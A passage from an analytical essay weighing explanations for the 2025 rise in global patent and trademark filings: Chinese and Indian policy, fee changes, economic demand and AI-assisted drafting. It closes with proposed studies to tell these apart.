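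In January 2021 the national patent office, the China National Intellectual Property Administration (CNIPA), told local governments to stop all payments for patent applications by that June and to phase out payments for granted patents by 2025. The five-year plan for 2021 to 2025 also replaced the target for patents per 10,000 people with a target for "high-value" patents, such as those in strategic industries or with protection abroad.

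CNIPA has also run campaigns against "abnormal" applications, such as those with invented data, copies of existing designs or products, and near-identical ideas that an applicant has filed separately to raise the count. CNIPA sends lists of suspicious applications to local authorities, who press the applicants to withdraw them. A withdrawn application normally still counts as a filing in the statistics, so the campaigns reduce WIPO's total mainly by discouraging people from filing such applications.

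Applications at CNIPA grew by 9% in 2024, the fastest rate since 2018, and continued to rise in 2025, even though all of this should have slowed them. Subsidies are therefore a good explanation of why China files so much, but they don't explain the 2025 increase well, because the last payments were due to end that year.

Other incentives survived, including a corporate income tax rate of 15% instead of the usual 25% for companies that qualify as high-technology enterprises, which they need intellectual property to do. Chinese universities get up to 85% off their patent fees, as IPWatchdog noted in 2021. Chinese companies also do more research than they used to, and some of the growth in filings surely reflects real inventions. Residents filed 4,977 applications per $100 billion of economic output in 2024, up from 4,181 in 2014, according to WIPO. So economic growth accounts for part of the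 increase, and applicants also became more inclined to file.

Only 6.9% of Chinese applicants' filings in 2024 were abroad, and those foreign filings grew by only 2.8% that year. This favours a cause inside China, since a general improvement in Chinese technology should also increase foreign applications. Domestic incentives would produce this pattern, and so would AI-assisted drafting, which makes the most difference where other costs are low. The sceptic's argument from China's steady 7% growth is also weaker if subsidies supported the earlier growth and then disappeared, because something else must then have kept the total rising at the same pace.

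### Why did design filings fall?

The decline in design filings is easier to reconcile with Chinese policy. An office can register a design without the long examination that an invention patent requires, and producing a slightly different lamp or bottle takes little research. Designs are therefore an easy way to collect a subsidy, and filings made for that purpose should fall sharply when the payments stop.

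The international figures also suggest that the fall was domestic. Applicants filed 10,344 international design applications through the Hague System in 2025, 9.4% more than in 2024, and the number of designs in them rose by 5.2% to a record 28,588. WIPO's *Hague Yearly Review 2026* (2026) attributes the growth largely to China and the United States. Designs filed at the European Union Intellectual Property Office (EUIPO) rose by about 6%, judging from the totals in ERA Portal Austria's *EUIPO receives record number of applications in 2025* (2026). Part of that rise may come from a May 2025 EU reform that lets applicants put designs for unrelated products into one application.

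If international and European filings rose while the world total fell by 67,000, filings at national offices elsewhere must have dropped by more than that. The drop was most likely in China, which is by far the largest source of designs. Chinese residents filed 97.3% of the designs their national office received in 2024, according to WIPO's *Designs highlights*. An earlier fall, in 2014, came from China. China's role in the latest fall is still an inference, and it doesn't show whether applicants reacted to lost subsidies, stricter checks or weak demand for consumer goods.

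### Trademarks and the economy

Companies register trademarks when they launch products or enter markets, so the number of filings should follow the economy. On 23 November 2026, five days after WIPO published its report, the EUIPO released a research paper on this relationship. Brachmann (2026) reports in *EUIPO Research Paper Shows EU Trademark Filings Cointegrated with GDP Growth, Recession* that trademark filings in the EU and gross domestic product (GDP) are cointegrated, meaning they move together over the long run.

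Cointegration is more demanding than correlation. Any two quantities that grow for decades will look related, even if they have nothing to do with each other. To test for more than that, an economist can fit an equation such as:

log(filings) = a + b × log(GDP) + gap

The number *b* is the percentage by which filings rise in the long run when GDP rises by 1%. The gap is the part of filings that GDP leaves unexplained. It keeps returning to its average if the two series are cointegrated, but can drift further and further away if they merely happen to be growing at the same time.

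If *b* is 1.5 and GDP grows by 2%, filings should rise by about 3% in the long run. If filings start at the level the equation predicts and instead rise by 9% in one year, they end the year about 6% too high and should grow more slowly for some time afterwards. If they start 6% too low, the same 9% rise brings them back to the predicted level.

In 2025, EU trademark applications grew by 9.1% to 196,886, while the EU economy grew by about 1.5%. For that year's GDP growth to explain the whole increase, *b* would have to be about 6, which is hard to believe. Recovery from a weak period is more plausible, since world filings had fallen in 2022 and 2023. But the long-run relationship does not show how much of the 2025 increase was recovery and how much had another cause, such as AI.

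Germany's increase is even harder to explain. Its economy barely grew in 2025, yet the number of trademark classes at its national office rose by 19.9%, according to Domain Brief's *Beim Deutschen Patent- und Markenamt steigen die Markenanmeldungen um ein Fünftel* (2026), a German summary of WIPO's figures. The office attributes the increase mainly to strong demand from China, and applicants in China accounted for 60.9% of the classes from abroad. But applicants in Germany contributed 11.4 percentage points of the growth and foreign applicants only 8.5, so Chinese demand can't be the whole explanation, and Germany's weak economy gives no reason to expect such a rise among domestic applicants.

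Chinese companies also filed more in the rest of Europe. In the first half of 2025, applicants based in China filed 20% more EU trademark applications than a year earlier, while applicants in the EU filed 3.2% more, according to CITMA's *EUIPO reaches 5 million applications*. Chinese applicants therefore accounted for about 40% of the growth in those six months. Filings by EU applicants rose 9.4% over the whole year, so the recovery within Europe apparently strengthened in the second half.

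The Chinese office received 0.3% fewer trademark classes in 2025, but applicants from China contributed about 10% of the world's growth, so they must have filed more elsewhere. In World IP Review's *Behind the numbers*, Chris Li describes Chinese companies as protecting their brands in more and more foreign markets. Li is promoting a convention for the lawyers who would serve these companies, but the figures support the general point. Chinese applications through WIPO's international trademark system fell by 4.9%, which suggests that the companies applied directly to foreign offices. If exporters moved sales to Europe because of American tariffs, their filings would show much the same pattern even without AI.

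India contributed the most to world trademark growth, at 17%, and the United States contributed about 10%. Applications rose by 4%, almost exactly as fast as the number of classes, so the recovery came from more applications, not from companies naming more classes in each one.

### Fee increases and deadlines

A fee increase can move thousands of filings from one year to another without any change in how much people invent. The British increase of April 2026 probably did this.

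The USPTO raised its patent fees on 19 January 2025 and its trademark fees a day earlier. Applicants could avoid the increase by filing in late 2024 or the first weeks of 2025. Applications that moved into December 2024 lowered the 2025 count, so the change may explain a little of the decline in American filings but none of the world's growth. The new schedule also added a surcharge for follow-up applications filed more than six years after the original, which may have led some applicants not to file at all. The 2% rise in new American patent filings in the year to September 2025 does not show any early filing, because that year includes the months before and after the change.

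There is so far no comparable evidence of a policy effect in Japan or South Korea, which together added about 70,000 patent applications, nearly a third of the world increase. No known fee change or deadline explains Japan's December surge or South Korea's 7.9% growth.

### Why policy doesn't rule out AI

Even in India, incentives explain the number of university applications better than they explain why growth sped up in 2025. The fee cut was four years old by then. Competition between universities could have increased its effect over time, because a university has to file more to keep its rank when its rivals file more. But filings from every group of applicants at the Indian office grew faster in 2025 than in 2024, including those from individuals and start-ups, which university rankings don't cover.

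If each group had repeated its 2024 growth rate, the office would have received about 124,500 applications in 2025, but it received 9,800 more. Universities filed only about a third of this excess, and individuals filed a quarter. Something else seems to have encouraged many kinds of applicants at once. It could be AI-assisted drafting or the Indian government's other measures, which include lower fees for start-ups and small businesses and an awareness programme that has reached more than 2.5 million students and teachers. But those measures also began well before 2025, so they don't easily explain that year's excess either.

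Policy and AI can also reinforce each other in raising filings. Suppose an Indian university pays an attorney 30,000 rupees to draft an application. With the old filing fee of 8,000 rupees, the total is 38,000. The 80% discount on the fee cuts the total to 31,600, a saving of only 17%. If the university then uses a chatbot to cut the drafting cost to 5,000 rupees, the total falls to 6,600. In this example AI saves the university far more than the discount did, but the university still files mainly because published applications earn it ranking marks. These costs are illustrative, and nobody has measured how many Indian universities draft with AI.

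The subjects of the applications suggest a further overlap between government policy and AI. Computer technology's share of Indian filings rose from 16.3% to 19.1% in the year to March 2026, according to *India must shift to value‑driven patent ecosystem as filings cross 1.4 lakh*, an IANS news report on a Nasscom study. In calendar year 2025, computer-related applications made up about a quarter of the increase at the office. Some of these applications are for AI itself. Mani cites another Nasscom study, which found that among the 15 largest filers of AI patents in India, academic institutions obtained patents on 1.1% of their applications and companies on 44.1%. Government policy adds to the count of AI filings when it leads a university to file a weak application on an AI system to improve its ranking.

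The same difficulty arises in China, where the government promotes AI research and inventors produce about three-quarters of the world's generative AI patent families. It would be a mistake to attribute all of those filings to either policy or AI. If a university or company would not have filed an application without both the incentive and the technology, there is no correct way to divide the credit between them.

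## Which explanation fits the pattern of filings

All four explanations are compatible with a record 3.9 million patent applications, but they predict growth in different countries, technologies and kinds of application. WIPO publishes figures on many of these.

### What should have happened under each explanation

If companies are patenting more AI, filings should grow most in the countries with the largest AI industries, chiefly the United States and China. The growth should be in computing and related fields and come from technology companies.

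If researchers are using AI to invent more, filings should grow wherever laboratories use it, and in fields such as drugs, materials and chips. International applications should also rise, up to a year after the first domestic filings, because good inventions are worth protecting in several countries.

If AI has made applications cheaper, the cost model implies that most of the growth will be in low-fee home filings by people without attorneys and companies that file in bulk. Filings could grow in every field, but they should grow more in software than in chemistry because an applicant can describe a program without laboratory work.

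If policy and the economy are driving filings, growth should differ between countries and change when rules change, and patents, trademarks and designs can move in different directions.

| | More patents on AI | More inventions made with AI | Cheaper applications | Policy and the economy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Country | United States, China | Wherever laboratories use AI | Where fees are low and people can file alone | Where incentives or business conditions changed |
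| Technology | Computing and nearby fields | Drugs, materials, chips | All fields, software most | Fields that governments or markets favour |
| Type of right | Patents, perhaps some trademarks | Mostly patents | All three, patents most | Each can go its own way |
| Applicant | Technology companies | Companies and universities with laboratories | Newcomers and bulk filers | Whoever the incentive reaches |
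| Home or international | Both | Both, international later | Mostly home | Mostly home for incentives, both in a boom |

The last column is the easiest to match, because a sceptic can find some policy or economic change that fits almost any pattern. A good fit therefore means little without separate evidence that the change affected filings, as there is for India's university rankings.

### American filings fell

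Applicants living in the United States filed 489,766 patent applications worldwide in 2025, 5.5% fewer than the 518,364 that WIPO had reported for 2023. The fall was probably closer to 6%, because the growth rate that WIPO later gave for 2024 implies that it had revised the 2023 figure up to about 521,000. American researchers and attorneys had access to some of the world's best AI models throughout this period. If access to AI were enough to raise filings, the United States should have been among the fastest-growing countries.

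Some large companies that develop AI also cut back. Microsoft had 1,237 PCT applications published in 2024 and 554 in 2025, according to WIPO. Apple's fell from 1,202 to 812 and Google's from 1,236 to 1,020. Microsoft and Google's parent company both own many generative AI patents, so a company can patent a lot of AI while filing fewer international applications overall. WIPO reports that American PCT filings have fallen for four years in a row, so the decline began in 2022, and OpenAI released ChatGPT only at the end of that year.

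This comparison favours policy and the economy, though partly by default, since nobody has shown which policy or economic change caused the fall.

Those who believe that AI is increasing invention can reasonably reply that Americans may be inventing as much as before but protecting each invention in fewer countries. In 2024, Americans filed about 270,000 applications at home and 232,000 abroad. A 5% cut in filings abroad would account for the whole decline in 2025 without any drop in inventions. Applications at the US office rose 0.9% in 2025, to 608,876, according to the IP5 Offices' *Key IP5 Statistical Indicators 2025* (2026), a preliminary count from the five largest patent offices. However, over half of the US office's applications come from abroad.

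The data company IFI CLAIMS instead reported that US patent applications fell by 9% in 2025, to their lowest level since 2019. It probably counts applications when the office publishes them, in which case most of that fall would reflect filings from 2023 and 2024. Even the more favourable figures put US growth far below the world's 6%. AI could still have raised US filings slightly, but a large increase from AI would have to have been offset by something else that reduced filings by a similar amount.

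### International applications barely grew

A PCT application costs much more than a filing at home and is mainly useful to applicants who expect to want protection in several countries. Applicants filed about 275,900 in 2025, only 2,000 more than in 2024. If PCT applications had grown by 6%, as patent applications did overall, the increase would have been about 16,400. The next table compares PCT filings with all patent applications from the same countries.

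| Applicants' country | All patent applications, 2025 | PCT applications, 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| China | about +6% to +9% | +5.3% |
| Japan | +11.3% | −1.0% |
| South Korea | +7.9% | +4.9% |
| India | +37.5% | −32.4% |
| Germany | −0.6% | −1.8% |
| United States | −2.4% | −3.0% |
| World | +6% | +0.7% |

In all six countries, the expensive kind of application did worse than the total. This supports the explanations based on cheaper applications and domestic incentives, which both mainly add filings at home, and counts against the explanation that AI is producing a surge of valuable inventions. There is also no sign of newcomers. Businesses accounted for 89.6% of published PCT applications in 2025, up from 89.1% the year before, and individuals for only 3.5%.

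India is the most extreme case. Its educational institutions filed more than 50,000 applications at home in 2025, but only one of them, the Indian Institute of Technology, was among the 50 universities with the most published PCT applications. It had 78. *2025年の PCT出願件数統計* (2026), from the Japanese patent firm Shiga Patent, relays one explanation for the fall in India's PCT filings. On this account, a government campaign introduced start-ups, small companies and universities to the PCT, and with experience they have turned to cheaper choices, such as filing only in India or applying directly in the United States and Europe.

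One company may also have distorted the Indian figures. Jio Platforms, a telecommunications and technology firm, had 87 PCT applications published in 2024 and 1,058 in 2025. If it filed many of the 1,058 in 2024, they would have inflated India's total for that year and made the fall in 2025 look steeper.

The best defence of the AI-assisted invention explanation is that PCT applications lag first filings. Those made in 2025 mostly follow first filings from 2024, so India's jump in 2025 and Japan's extraordinary December could not have had much effect on PCT numbers yet. Shiga Patent reports that some observers expect India's PCT filings to recover in 2026 for this reason.

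Japan's PCT applications in 2026 will provide a clearer test. WIPO calculates that Japanese applicants file about 23 PCT applications for every 100 applications they filed at home the year before. If the roughly 51,600 extra applications from December 2025 follow that pattern, they will add almost 12,000 PCT applications in 2026, raising Japan's total by 25% and the world's by 4%. If Japan's total hardly changes, the applicants probably did not think most of those inventions were worth protecting abroad.

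However, timing does not explain why PCT applications grew by only 0.7% in 2025, after patent applications had grown by 4.9% in 2024. Applicants in China filed at least 153,000 more patent applications in 2024 than in 2023, and then about 3,700 more PCT applications in 2025 than in 2024. That is a little over two extra PCT applications for every 100 extra patent applications, compared with about four per 100 usually in China. The extra Chinese applications seem less likely than the others to lead to protection abroad, but some of them evidently did.

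Applicants also haven't simply switched from the PCT to direct filings abroad. The PCT's share of foreign filings did fall in 2024, from 55.6% to 53.3%, but national phase entries fell by 3.7%, which implies that total foreign filings by the two routes grew by only about half a percent.

### Designs fell although images became cheap

Design filings fell by 4.3%. If the cost of preparing an application is what holds people back, filings should have risen sharply, because an image generator can produce a hundred lamp shapes in an afternoon. According to WIPO, furniture and household goods made up 16.7% of design filings in 2024, and textiles and accessories made up another 16.7%. It is easy to generate plausible variations on a product in both areas.

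Design filings through the Hague System rose, including by 27.5% from the United States and 21.4% from China. The leading applicants were Huawei, with 1,200 published designs, and Xiaomi, with 659. Both are large electronics companies with products to sell, so the growth doesn't appear to come from amateurs using image generators.

Patent applications grew at home and stagnated on the international route, while design applications fell at home and grew internationally. This contrast matters more than the fall in designs alone. A general drop in the cost of preparing applications should have raised home filings for both rights. National incentives and checks can easily raise one and lower the other, so the contrast favours policy as the explanation.

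A defender of the cost explanation can answer that drawings were never the main obstacle. A design right is of little use without a product to make and sell, and the applicant still has to pay the official fee and supply consistent views of the product. AI would then have only a small effect on design filings, and a fall in China could easily hide it. For example, if Chinese applicants filed 10% fewer designs in 2025, applicants elsewhere must have filed about 3.6% more for the world total to fall by 67,000.

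That answer is fairly convincing. The fall in design filings is good evidence against the idea that AI raises filings of every kind. It is weak evidence against the idea that AI-assisted drafting raises patent filings, because writing is a much larger part of the cost of a patent application than of a design application.

### Growth in fields far from AI

WIPO's worldwide figures by technology end with 2024, when green technology applications grew faster than patent applications as a whole. For 2025, the best substitute is the PCT applications published that year, which WIPO sorts into 35 fields. Published applications rose in 15 fields and fell in 19. The next table shows changes since 2022, calculated from WIPO's counts.

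| Field | Change in 2025 | Change from 2022 to 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Computer technology | −0.2% | −9.4% |
| IT methods for management | −7.2% | −19.5% |
| Digital communication | +6.1% | +14.2% |
| Semiconductors | +6.1% | +6.8% |
| Pharmaceuticals | −2.1% | −8.4% |
| Biotechnology | −3.9% | +0.4% |
| Materials and metallurgy | +7.9% | +20.2% |
| Electrical machinery and energy | +4.6% | +23.1% |
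| Furniture and games | +6.3% | −5.4% |
| Civil engineering | +4.6% | −5.5% |

Fields far from AI grew in 2025, and materials and metallurgy grew fastest. The two software fields shrank. This is evidence against the idea that patents on AI are driving filings in general. But furniture and civil engineering only partly recovered, since both fields were still smaller than in 2022.

The evidence for AI-assisted invention is mixed. Filings in materials research, one of the areas where AI should help most, have grown every year since 2021. But they had already grown by about 7.5% in 2022, and later growth of between 5% and 8% a year shows no clear break in 2023. This doesn't rule out a gradual effect, because specialised AI models for chemistry existed before ChatGPT. The declines in pharmaceuticals and biotechnology are harder to reconcile with a broad rise in invention, because drug companies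 have used AI heavily and usually want protection in many countries.

Demand for particular products explains more of the pattern. People are buying electric cars and mobile networks, and the firms that supply them are filing more. Two battery makers, LG Energy Solution and Contemporary Amperex Technology, accounted for roughly half of the growth in electrical machinery applications, if the share of their applications in that field stayed constant. Huawei had 923 more PCT applications published than in 2024, and over half of its applications are in digital communication. The filings therefore fit the economic explanation better, although some of the new demand for chips and network equipment comes from AI data centres.

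Those who attribute the rise in filings to patents on AI can object that PCT applications are the wrong measure. Few generative AI patent families cover more than one jurisdiction, so a boom in AI patents could consist almost entirely of domestic filings, especially in China. The objection is sound, but it also limits what the boom could mean, because most owners have not sought protection for these inventions abroad. WIPO's worldwide breakdown for 2025, due in the 2027 edition, will be a fairer test.

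### Why totals cannot settle the matter

The causes overlap in the United States as well as in India and China. In December 2025 the USPTO added a decision by its director to its examination manual, and that decision makes AI inventions easier to patent. MoFo Tech's *AI Trends For 2026* predicts that AI companies will file more in 2026 as a result. If they do, both AI and policy will have caused the rise, and adding the two effects would count the same applications twice.

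A second difficulty is that AI spread almost everywhere at once. Economists often estimate the effect of a new tool by comparing people who have it with similar people who don't. If Danes had no access to AI, the gap of about 16 percentage points between Swedish and Danish growth in patent applications would be a rough estimate of its effect. Since they do have access, the gap must come from differences in how Swedes and Danes use AI or from something else, and the totals don't show which.

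Comparing filings in 2025 with those from the years before ChatGPT doesn't isolate the effect of AI, because interest rates, trade policy, subsidies and patent fees also changed over that period. There is no comparison group of applicants who faced all those changes without AI.

One company's decision to file more can also raise a country's total without a national surge in invention. Finland's PCT filings rose by 43.8% in 2025, and Shiga Patent attributes much of the rise to Nokia. Japan's December surge may have a similarly narrow source.

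Even the number of AI patents varies by source. IFI CLAIMS's *Inventing AI* counts 209,518 AI patent applications worldwide in 2025, of which 23% were directly related to generative AI. WIPO's figure for AI-related patent families published that year is more than twice as high, although a count of families should normally be lower than a count of applications. The two organisations must be defining AI very differently, and the estimated contribution of AI patents to the world total depends on which definition is used.

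### Studies that could separate the explanations

Better evidence would come from following individual applicants and applications. Four kinds of study look feasible, and the explanations imply different results for each.

| Study | More patents on AI | More inventions made with AI | Cheaper applications | Policy and the economy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Applicants before and after they adopt drafting tools | Filings rise at firms working on AI, with or without the tools | Engineers report more inventions, and firms file the usual share | Firms file a larger share of the same inventions | Filings change equally at firms with and without the tools |
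| AI-written text by office and year | Applications about AI supply the growth, whoever wrote them | Growth is unrelated to the amount of AI-written text | Filings grow most where AI-written text increases most | Growth follows changes in rules or demand |
| Filings from 2025 followed to grant or abandonment | Grants rise mainly for AI | Grants rise about as fast as filings, in many fields | Grants rise much less than filings | Success is low among applicants with incentives to file |
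| Applicants' own disclosures | AI is the subject of most added applications | Many applicants used AI to reach the invention | Many would not have filed without AI drafting | Most would have filed anyway |

The study of drafting tools should take place inside companies, because they have a record of what they chose not to file. Engineers usually report an idea to the patent department, which decides whether to apply. Suppose a company receives 200 reports a year and files 100 applications, then files 130 after it adopts a drafting tool. If it still receives 200 reports, cheaper applications are the likely reason. If reports have risen to 260, the engineers are inventing more, or at least reporting more, and the drafting tool is probably not the cause.

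The main risk is that companies buy a drafting tool because they already plan to file more. A large company could avoid this by giving the tool to its departments in random order, the design described in the materials paper that MIT disowned. The company should also record the patent budget, since a department that saves money on drafting may be given a smaller one.

Researchers can estimate how much of the text in a set of applications is AI-written without identifying which applications a chatbot wrote. *Government AI Use as a Monitoring Primitive* (2026) describes an earlier study that made this kind of estimate for peer reviews at AI conferences soon after ChatGPT's release. The study found that AI had probably written or substantially modified 6.5% to 16.9% of the text.

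The principle is simple. Suppose a certain word appears in 1% of sentences written by people and 5% of sentences written by AI. If it appears in 1.4% of the sentences in a collection, and *a* is the share written by AI, then:

1.4 = (1 − *a*) × 1 + *a* × 5

This gives *a* = 0.1, or 10%. The actual method uses many words and finds the share that makes the observed text most probable. Researchers could repeat the estimate for each patent office and year, much as *Government AI Use as a Monitoring Primitive* compares government documents from two political systems.

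A method for detecting AI writing in patents needs samples of patent text written by people and by AI. *PATENTWRITER* (2025) found that abstracts written by language models were longer, more uniform and less readable than those written by people. But it tested GPT-4o and LLaMA 3, and newer models may write differently. *Towards Automated Quality Assurance of Patent Specifications* (2025) reports that detection methods face significant challenges in real-world use. Researchers can check a method by running it on applications from 2019, when any text it attributes to a chatbot is an error, and then comparing the error rate across offices, languages and fields.

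A high share of AI-written text would not show that AI had added applications, because many of the applicants would have filed without it. Comparing offices is more useful. If AI-written text rose as much in Denmark and Finland, where filings fell, as in Norway and Sweden, where they grew, cheaper drafting would be a poor explanation of the difference.

Following the 2025 filings to their outcomes will take longer. JPO (2026) already reports examination requests and patent registrations by year of filing, the kind of data this requires. Applications at the Japanese office rose by 17% in 2025. Suppose that 100 applications used to produce 45 patents. The added applications are as good as the old ones if the 117 now filed produce about 53 patents, and worth very little if the total is still 45.

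Applicants in Japan can wait three years before requesting examination, and the JPO aims to reach a final decision within an average of 14 months of the request. Most outcomes for the 2025 filings should therefore be known by early 2030. Researchers would have to allow for changes in examination over that time. For instance, the new American rules could raise the grant rate for AI patents even if the inventions are no better.

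Patent offices could get an answer sooner by asking applicants. The form should have separate questions on whether AI helped with the invention, whether it helped write the application, and whether the applicant would have filed without it. The last question comes closest to measuring how many filings AI has added, which the totals don't show, although some applicants will only be able to guess.

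Many applicants will also be reluctant to say whether they used AI, because of the legal risks over inventorship. An anonymous survey would help, and so would randomised response, in which each applicant privately tosses a coin, answers yes if it lands heads, and answers truthfully if it lands tails. A yes then doesn't prove that any one applicant used AI. But if 60% of a large group say yes, about 50 of those percentage points come from the coin. The other 10 come from the half who answered truthfully, so about 20% of applicants used AI.
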